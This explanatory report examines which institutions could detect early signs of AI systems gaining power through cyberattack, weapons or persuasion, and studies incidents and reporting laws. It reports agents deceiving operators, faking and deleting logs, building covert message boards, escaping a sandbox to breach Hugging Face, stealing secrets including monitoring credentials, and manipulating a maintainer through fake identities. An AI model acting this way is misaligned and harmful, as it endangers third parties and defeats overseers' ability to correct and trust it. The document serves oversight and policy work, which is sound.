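# Who watches for early signs of AI threats by cyberattack, weapons or persuasion, and what goes unwatched

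## The three routes, their early signs and the institutions placed to see them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act as agents that run programs, send messages, open accounts and work for hours without a person approving each step. Some researchers fear that such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended and gather so much power that nobody could stop it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes this outcome as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or undo what it does. Experts disagree about how likely that is, and some think it implausible. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control, knew of no confirmed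 case as of June 2026.

The underlying fear is that an AI system will be misaligned. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including keeping to the limits people have set for it (AISI, 2026). The word has other meanings, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) uses the term "takeover avoidance" for the one that matters here. The concern in that sense is a system that works towards undesirable effects in the real world and has reason to hide its true objective until people can no longer interfere.

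Such a system need not be hostile. Almost any long-range goal is easier to reach with more computers, money, permissions and helpers, and harder to reach after a shutdown. Even a system with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore seek these resources and try to avoid being shut down.

### Three ways to gain power

On the cyber-led route, a misaligned AI breaks into computer systems, takes control of them or copies itself onto them. On the weapons-led route, it obtains weapons, especially biological ones, or threatens to use them. On the persuasion-led route, it wins over, manipulates or recruits people. Each route would probably produce precursors (observable events or patterns that tend to come before serious harm) while there is still time to act.

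Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening. The distinction comes from military intelligence, where Cold War analysts listed events that would precede a missile launch or an invasion. The researchers propose seven indicators of loss of control, including manipulation, deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and find indications of all seven in experiments or in products already on sale.

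The clearest early sign of the cyber-led route is an agent accessing systems it has no reason to use for its task. Other signs are an agent acquiring permissions nobody granted it, or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a machine outside its developer's control. In a mild case in 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, created more than 4,000 fake user records to cover the loss, and wrongly told its operator that nobody could restore the original. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see a rudimentary form of self-preservation in this. Training a system to finish tasks and look successful could equally have caused it, and the log of its actions would look much the same either way.

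For the weapons-led route, the standard example of an early sign is an order for synthetic DNA that matches part of a dangerous pathogen. Another is a set of innocent-looking orders, split among several suppliers, whose pieces can be joined to make such a sequence. An even earlier sign might be a model giving somebody usable help with a chemical or biological weapon. People usually discuss these signs with a human terrorist in mind, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists both misaligned AI systems and malicious people as possible sources of mass harm from dangerous capabilities, a category that includes cyberweapons and chemical and biological threats. An AI system would need a person or an automated laboratory to handle the material, so the supplier's records would show a customer, an address and a sequence, but quite possibly nothing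 about what had prompted the order.

The early signs of the persuasion route are the hardest to identify. A model might cultivate certain users over many conversations, who then post, pay or run code on its behalf. Several new accounts might press one person for the same decision. Someone with authority over an AI system might start waiving checks on it after long conversations with it. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) studies one part of this route, communication by an AI that may sway people into decisions that weaken how they develop, contain, oversee or govern AI systems. It leaves persuasion of the mass public to social scientists.

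The simplest form of recruitment had already appeared by 2023. In tests before OpenAI released GPT-4 that year, the model hired a gig worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model made up an excuse.

Persuasion is hard to track by counting incidents, because a single friendly conversation isn't evidence of anything. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through an eight-step procedure for deciding which ones deserve international attention. The procedure picked up psychological harm to chatbot users only when it grouped many small interactions together, because each one fell below the threshold on its own. That case didn't involve an AI seeking power, but recruitment by conversation would probably also show up only across many interactions.

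### Why real cases mix routes

The clearest real example comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026. AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

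In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

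The operation combined the aim of the cyber-led route with the method of the persuasion-led one. An analyst who saw only the code would have found an ordinary attempt at sabotage, and one who saw only the accounts would have found a handful of fake users.

The agent was trying to finish the task AISI had set, not to gain power, and AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside tests. It is less clear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so the belief that it was all a simulation is a poor excuse.

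The weapons-led route is also likely to draw on the other two. A system trying to obtain a pathogen would have to get past a supplier's checks by deceiving staff, breaking into the ordering system or finding a willing human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the dangers differently, into autonomous misalignment, misuse by people, organisational failure and competition, but it also says that the pathways overlap and that nobody should assume they are independent. For instance, misuse may involve an autonomous system, and competition may weaken the safeguards against one.

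Researchers have not settled how much alarm a combination of signs should cause. On the 0-to-5 warning scale of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, three or more indicators in a single case are one of the criteria for level 4. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) is more cautious. It interprets earlier studies as leaving open which combination of behaviours would distinguish a system approaching loss of control from isolated failures in particular tests. An institution looking for precursors today would have to choose its own list of signs.

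### Five questions about coverage

A precursor is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Gomez and colleagues describe part of this path as a chain in which someone must be able to detect the relevant data, a definition must count the event as an incident, and a threshold must trigger a report. If an early step fails, the later ones fail too. Even criteria written for this purpose can miss cases. Gomez and colleagues included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin as a near-miss involving weapons, meaning an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so, and their own procedure discarded it. After a report is made, the information must also be shared and acted on, which makes five questions to ask about any institution and any precursor.

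- Does the institution hold the data? Often it holds a fragment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that signs of an AI incident can lie scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of applications, and that no single one of them can see every sign.

- Does it look for this sign? A company may keep logs for billing or fault-finding and never search them for anything else. Automated searches also miss a good deal: Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

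- Must it report the sign? The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, which rules out most precursors by definition. SB 53 makes an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near-misses in AI, although other high-risk fields collect them as a matter of routine.

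- May it share the sign? Privacy law, commercial confidentiality and official secrecy can each keep a record where it is.

- Does anyone have the job of acting on it? Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response.

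A "no" to any of the five is a coverage gap.

Who holds the records and who looks at them are separate questions, as AISI's own incident shows. The unsanctioned behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI had a record of every run, which its staff later used to reconstruct what happened, but it had no monitoring built to watch the agents as they worked. It was alerted by a general security warning about data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have discovered the behaviour much later, even with the same complete records.

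AISI is not unusual in this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported in October that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated "critical" until months after they happened.

### Monitoring is not testing

Much of what experts know about dangerous behaviour in AI comes from tests. Before a release, developers and government institutes give a model tasks under controlled conditions to see what it can do and what it tends to do. Monitoring means collecting evidence of what AI systems do among real users, companies and machines. It is needed to learn, for example, whether a model somewhere is writing convincing appeals from fake accounts, because a test can show only that a model is able to.

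Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in fields from cybersecurity to arms control, and came to see incidents that are neither attacks nor malfunctions in the usual sense as the central problem. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. By their account, the agent chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, and the service went down for 13 hours. This happened because a working agent had been put in a setting where it had the power to delete the live system.

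Good test results are also less reliable because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Somani and colleagues noted in 2025 that detection relied on tests before release and on developers' monitoring of their own models, with little independent checking. Openly published models are even harder to monitor, because anyone can download one, alter it and run it unobserved.

The boundary between testing and deployment is not always clear. AISI's incident began as a test but ended with real people receiving deceptive messages, at which point it was in effect a deployment. Developers also use powerful models inside their own companies before release, and AISI now counts this internal use as a source of harm in its own right, alongside deliberate misuse of public products.

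### Who holds which records

Seven kinds of institution hold records in which precursors could appear. Four of them need defining. A computer emergency response team (CERT) receives reports of cyberattacks, warns others and helps victims respond. An inference provider runs AI models on its own computers and sells their output. Synthesis companies make DNA and RNA to order. AI safety institutes, such as AISI, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

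| Institution | Cyber-led route | Weapons-led route | Persuasion-led route |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERTs | Victims' reports of break-ins, samples of malicious software, addresses of attacking machines | Reports of break-ins at laboratories or suppliers | Reports of fraudulent messages and impersonation that accompany a break-in |
| Cloud and inference providers | Customer accounts, bills, network traffic, requests to models where the provider keeps them | The same records, where a customer uses a model or a biological design tool on rented machines | Text that models on their machines produce, where the provider keeps it |
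| Synthesis companies | Security logs of their own ordering systems | Sequences on order, customers' names and addresses, results of checks | Correspondence with customers, including attempts to talk staff past a check |
| AI safety institutes | Results and transcripts of hacking tests | Results of tests of biological and chemical knowledge | Results of tests of persuasion and deception |
| Online platforms | Logins, links and, on sites for programmers, code that users submit | Posts and messages about weapons, where the platform can read them | Accounts, posts, messages and technical traces that tie accounts together |
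| Intelligence agencies | Intercepts and other intelligence on foreign hacking | Intelligence on weapons programmes and terrorist groups | Intelligence on foreign influence operations |
| Developers | Logs of their own agents, users' conversations, records of access to model weights | Conversations that safety filters flag, results of their own tests | Users' conversations with their models, staff exchanges with internal models |

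Even in a small case, the evidence is spread across several rows of the table. In July 2026 AISI had the transcripts of its agents' work, and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, had the fake accounts and the proposed code. GitHub learned of the agents' activity from AISI.

Outsiders can see some of these signs without anyone's permission. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 observable traces and rate how feasible each is to collect through open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly accessible data. They rate feasibility as high for conversations that users publish themselves and for activity in public code repositories. They rate it as low for an AI system making unexpected outside connections or copying itself from one set of machines to another, which would be about the most direct sign of the cyber-led route. The rating for that trace rises to high with a regulator's access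 to closed records.

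## The Hugging Face breach: emergency response teams and incident-reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in, though nobody had told them to attack another company. They were inside part of its production systems from 11 to 13 July.

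Few organisations are better placed than these two to spot such an early sign of an AI threat by cyberattack. Both kept detailed logs, ran automated alarms and had staff on call. Even so, nobody knew whose agents had carried out the attack until a week after it ended.

### Who noticed, and who told whom

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through several related warnings from its alarm system. The system uses a language model to separate real warnings from daily noise, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the usual days. They had first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model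 that anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines.

Hugging Face could tell from the logs that software agents had carried out the breach, but not whose agents they were. On 16 July, when it published its account and said that it had told the police, it was considering two explanations. Either someone had broken the safeguards of a commercial model, or they had used a freely available model that had none. In both, a person had picked Hugging Face as a target, and the company did not list the possibility that a developer's own test had gone astray.

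OpenAI had been getting signs of trouble since May. According to its technical report of 26 August, they came from an internal store of software packages, one of the few services the isolated agents could reach. On 12 May an agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents were using the store to get onto the internet. Around then, an internal team saw both an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access. The agents were still exchanging messages a month later.

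On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a scan of OpenAI's internal network. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the responders correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package store to communicate with each other and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The people on duty may have had little guidance. OpenAI has since promised written triggers for escalating this kind of behaviour and clearer rules on who can halt a run, which suggests that neither was firmly in place in June.

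A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package store. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the store offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the store's maker, JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

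The two companies first spoke about the breach on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, where agents were by then attacking OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Responders began stopping the agents' runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

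OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the explanation until a routine courtesy notice connected their evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and its investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI told the public the next day.

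OpenAI now runs automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning during training and testing, and says these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though it is easier to catch an incident one has already studied. A new rule may matter more than the monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, staff would have stopped the run after the finding of 27 June.

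### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited in two organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the agents in much more detail than OpenAI's own account. Roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They were trying to fool the program that marked the test, and seem to have gone to Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI describes them more simply as looking for the answers.

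The agents put a lot of effort into faking or deleting records of their own actions, which is a problem for anyone who relies on logs. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked entries, though the fakes were all small trials and easy to spot. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in deleting its records, but they could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the machines that stored it.

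The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and the company twice invited them back with more data. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An internal research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, but the researchers could not question it because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The transcripts were also far too long to read in full, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model used in the attack. They found these agents unreliable and biased toward the attackers' account of events.

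The researchers agreed to the larger limits. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its response or the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. So the history of missed warnings, the part that matters most for monitoring, relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question.

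Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but not their conclusions.

### How emergency response teams work

A computer emergency response team (CERT) is the obvious public body to call about a break-in. In the United States, this is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Usually, a victim reports an intrusion and hands over evidence. Analysts extract technical indicators from it, such as the addresses of the attacking machines, the web domains they used and digital fingerprints of malicious files. The CERT then circulates these indicators, usually with a label stating how widely recipients may share them, and other organisations search their own logs for matches and block what they find.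 CERTs also pass reports of software flaws to the software's makers and publish warnings once a fix exists.

This works well against criminals and spies, who reuse their tools and attack many victims in similar ways. It assumes that the victim has the evidence and that the attacker is an outsider with reason to keep quiet. Neither assumption held in July, when OpenAI was the unwitting source of the attack, had the best evidence about it, and was willing to talk as soon as it understood what had happened. No CERT asks companies to check whether their own software has been attacking others.

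The indicators would also have been less useful than usual. Hugging Face described a swarm of short-lived computing environments that was controlled through public services and moved between them by itself. Blocking the services' addresses would mostly have hurt their ordinary users. The process for reporting software flaws did work as designed when OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in the package store on 6 July. But such a report doesn't need to tell the software maker that many test agents had found the flaw by working together.

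The law also requires a responsible person. The main American hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no clearly responsible party exists when AI systems act by themselves. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that if a foreign state had done the same thing, investigators would give the group a name and eventually seek an indictment or sanctions. Hugging Face had reported an unknown attacker to the police before OpenAI came forward. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether Hugging Face would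 withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive said that OpenAI had meant no harm.

### Control incidents and the voluntary channel

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA called this kind of event a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST's contribution came from the current version of the US AI safety institute. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set, whether to define the task or to keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent hijacked by a hacker's hidden instructions. The incident can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, and it need not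 affect anyone else.

American agencies already define a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers information or a computer system, or violates security rules or the law. They distinguish it from a control incident by saying that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments, or contacts outsiders without permission, could cause a control incident without anyone's computer being hacked. Contact with outsiders would include some early signs of the persuasion-led route, provided the operator had forbidden it.

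The message board shows why a separate category is useful. In its early weeks, the agents ran it without exploiting any flaw. They used credentials OpenAI had given them, on a service OpenAI had told them to use, and nobody had thought to forbid what they were using it for. An analyst looking for break-ins could reasonably have seen nothing wrong, but someone checking whether the agents were keeping to their task would have seen a problem at once and might have recorded at least a near-miss.

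The agencies' advice covers reporting as well as prevention. The last three of the ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also advise developers to set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would have given Hugging Face somewhere to send a suspicious network name. Incident reports usually come from the victim, but the voluntary channel in effect has the operator of the attacking system make the report.

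All of it is voluntary, and the agencies have put off creating a common severity scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promise four layers of controls and audits. That does not amount to a duty to report a particular event, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report when their agents break out.

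### California, New York and Illinois

State law comes closer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives the largest developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, define an incident in essentially the same way but set the ordinary limit at 72 hours.

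Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said that lawmakers had not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The statute covers four kinds of event. Two of them, a loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the threshold as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

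The fourth kind, a model's deception of its own developer, is harder to dismiss, and the question is closer than the official answer suggests. Such deception counts even if nobody is injured, as long as it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running, but the law exempts only deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. ExploitGym tests hacking, not whether a model will fake its own records. The agents did fake some records, on a small scale, and Wijk and colleagues published the evidence 16 days after Snow spoke. A regulator could still argue that the agents were trying to deceive a marking program, not OpenAI, or that the catastrophic risk was no higher as a result.

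If the breach had met the definition, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it, and there are four possible times. The table applies both time limits to each, although the 72-hour rules were not yet in force.

| Start of the clock | What OpenAI's staff had found | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message-board use and forbidden internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
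| 27 June | Agents communicating and moving through the network during a test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the package store | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July | The link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, they hardly matter, because OpenAI went public a day later. Counting from 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face, while a 15-day limit would have expired in the middle of the attack. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would be an improvement only if the law covered events like the one on 27 June, which it doesn't. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the shared definition.

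Penalties under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Outsiders will find it hard to check compliance because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the emergency office is due to start publishing its own summaries in 2027. California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation into the breach.

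Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 at the time, and since the attack they have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but it is disputed whether it had to.

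The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

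A second difficulty is that the duties in Article 55 begin once a model is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes, and the model mainly responsible for the breach was never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could fairly have argued that Article 55 did not apply. This gap is awkward because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased.

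The AI Office's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests covering security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites a Euronews report. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

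Press reports call this an investigation, which is fair, though a request for information is the mildest of the three enforcement powers described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine. The office can also evaluate models itself and demand access to them. The Next Web reported in July that the office had 36 staff.

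Reporting duties also don't help with incidents that nobody at the company has noticed. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in May, outside researchers found out first, and OpenAI reported it to the EU afterward.

### Should developers report near-misses?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September. The paper recommends extending mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigation of serious incidents, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must keep.

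Each of these measures would have made a difference in July. With better tracing, Hugging Face could have learned within hours whose agents it was dealing with. An independent investigator with a legal mandate could have asked about May and June, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to do. A duty to report near-misses would have covered the 27 June finding while there was still time to act on it, but the report would have helped only if an official had read it within days and asked why the test was still running.

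Hugging Face, too, would surely have wanted a warning that OpenAI's test agents were treating its site as a place to look for answers. On 13 and 26 May the agents had used access tokens that belonged to Hugging Face's users and had leaked onto the internet. On the second occasion they also set up small programs on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

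The most serious objection to reporting near-misses is that there would be too many. Models look for shortcuts all the time, and OpenAI says every leading model does this. If each attempt to get round a restriction counted, a large developer might have thousands to report every day, and an office of 36 people would learn less from them than from a handful of good reports. A threshold based on what the agent achieved would solve this. A rule covering agents that reach the internet without permission, or gain administrator rights, would have produced perhaps three or four reports from OpenAI between May and early July. The office could manage that many, though the estimate relies on hindsight and one company's account.

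Cost is a weaker objection to requiring reports of near-misses than to requiring full investigations. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days and still answered only part of the question, so regulators could not demand a similar investigation of every near-miss. A short report would add little work at OpenAI, which already plans to grade its agents' misbehaviour by severity, including attempts to cross boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Once staff have done that grading, they could send the worst cases to a regulator.

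Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A near-miss report is a written admission that a company knew of a problem, and if an attack follows, prosecutors and the victim's lawyers will ask why the company carried on. The company's lawyers might therefore advise staff to write less down, or its managers might decide not to monitor some training runs. GovAI proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Similarly, American pilots have long been able to report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and examines how mandatory reporting thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels.

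Protecting those who report near-misses would not affect a company that avoids looking for them. If developers must report only the near-misses they discover, one with poor monitoring will have fewer to report than a careful one. A reporting law would therefore also need to set a minimum standard of monitoring, which the American agencies so far only recommend.

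## What cloud and inference providers can see

OpenAI held most of the evidence in the July breach, because the models and the test were its own. But agents in ordinary use often depend on several companies, each of which gets a different part of the record. A cloud provider rents out the machines, an inference provider runs the model, and a software company may build the agent and sell it to the final customer.

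### What the records contain

Providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most ask for an email address and a means of payment, according to industry responses to the US Commerce Department described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider also has billing records, the internet addresses customers log in from, the number of chips they use and the volume of their traffic. An inference provider also receives customers' prompts and may keep them along with the model's answers.

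Account and traffic records are mostly relevant to the cyber-led route. An agent trying to copy itself or attack others might open an account with a stolen card, rent many more chips overnight or connect to thousands of unfamiliar machines. One practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said the most visible signs of an agent running its own model are surges in chip use and hardware set up without authorisation. A criminal or a badly written program could leave the same signs.

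These records are of little use for detecting threats from weapons or persuasion. On a bill, a tool for designing proteins looks much like any other heavy computing job, and writing persuasive messages takes so little computing that it would hardly show up. Prompts and answers would reveal far more. From them, an inference provider might notice one account writing to hundreds of people under different names, though it wouldn't learn whether anyone had received the messages or believed them.

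How much anyone can reconstruct depends on where the agent runs. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent, running in the cloud | The model provider logs each request, and the company logs what the agent does with its tools | The provider's half, if the customer has switched logging off |
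| An agent inside software sold to many clients | The software vendor, for all its clients | Each client sees only its own activity |
| An agent on a local machine that uses a model in the cloud | The provider logs requests, and the local machine stores files, screenshots and commands | The provider cannot see the local records |
| A downloaded model on a private machine | The machine's owner | No provider has any record |

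### Who looks at them now

Providers already search their records for their own reasons. Payment staff typically look for stolen cards, because the provider bears the loss. Security staff look for break-ins and customers' machines attacking others. Abuse staff follow up complaints about spam, malicious software and other breaches of the terms of service. Companies that sell access to models also screen prompts for dangerous requests.

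A misaligned agent could set off any of these alarms, but the staff who responded would probably treat it as fraud or abuse and close the account. That might well stop the agent for a while, but nobody would learn that no person was behind the account.

Companies that only rent out machines look at even less. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that opposed new duties for cloud companies, argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that these companies generally have no access to their customers' content and consider what customers do with the machines none of their business.

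### The argument from concentrated inference

Bollinger and colleagues think that an escaped agent's requests to the companies running its model are unusually promising for detection. They argue that an agent able to escape control would need the reasoning of a frontier model, one of the most capable available. According to a cybersecurity director they interviewed, running such a model takes at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and 72 or more for some designs. Few companies offer that on a large scale, so an agent without its own chips has to send each step of its reasoning to one of them. It can disguise what it writes and does, but it can't avoid making the requests. They also expect the number of requests to grow, because models increasingly gain ability by reasoning for longer over each answer.

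The researchers conclude that traffic to inference providers is the single most reliable place to detect an agent acting outside control. The study's chapter on infrastructure draws on a literature review and only four of the 14 interviews, and the phrase "single most reliable" comes from the cybersecurity director alone. Elsewhere they rate the feasibility of this kind of monitoring as medium, and they have had no real case to try it on.

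Bollinger and colleagues have in mind outsiders who work without help from AI companies. But requests to a model are encrypted in transit, so an observer on the network learns only that a machine contacted the provider, when, and roughly how much data it sent. Normally, only someone who runs part of the network or the service that looks up internet addresses can see even that much.

The observer would then have to pick out one agent among a huge number of legitimate programs making the same kind of request. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is not a reliable signal, and that odd patterns stand out only when their scale or timing is unusual. They estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, at a cost of about $75, which nobody would notice on a company's bill. A security engineer they interviewed said of years of attempts to flag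 abnormal behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Lists of known attack patterns had worked better, but no such list exists for an AI acting on its own.

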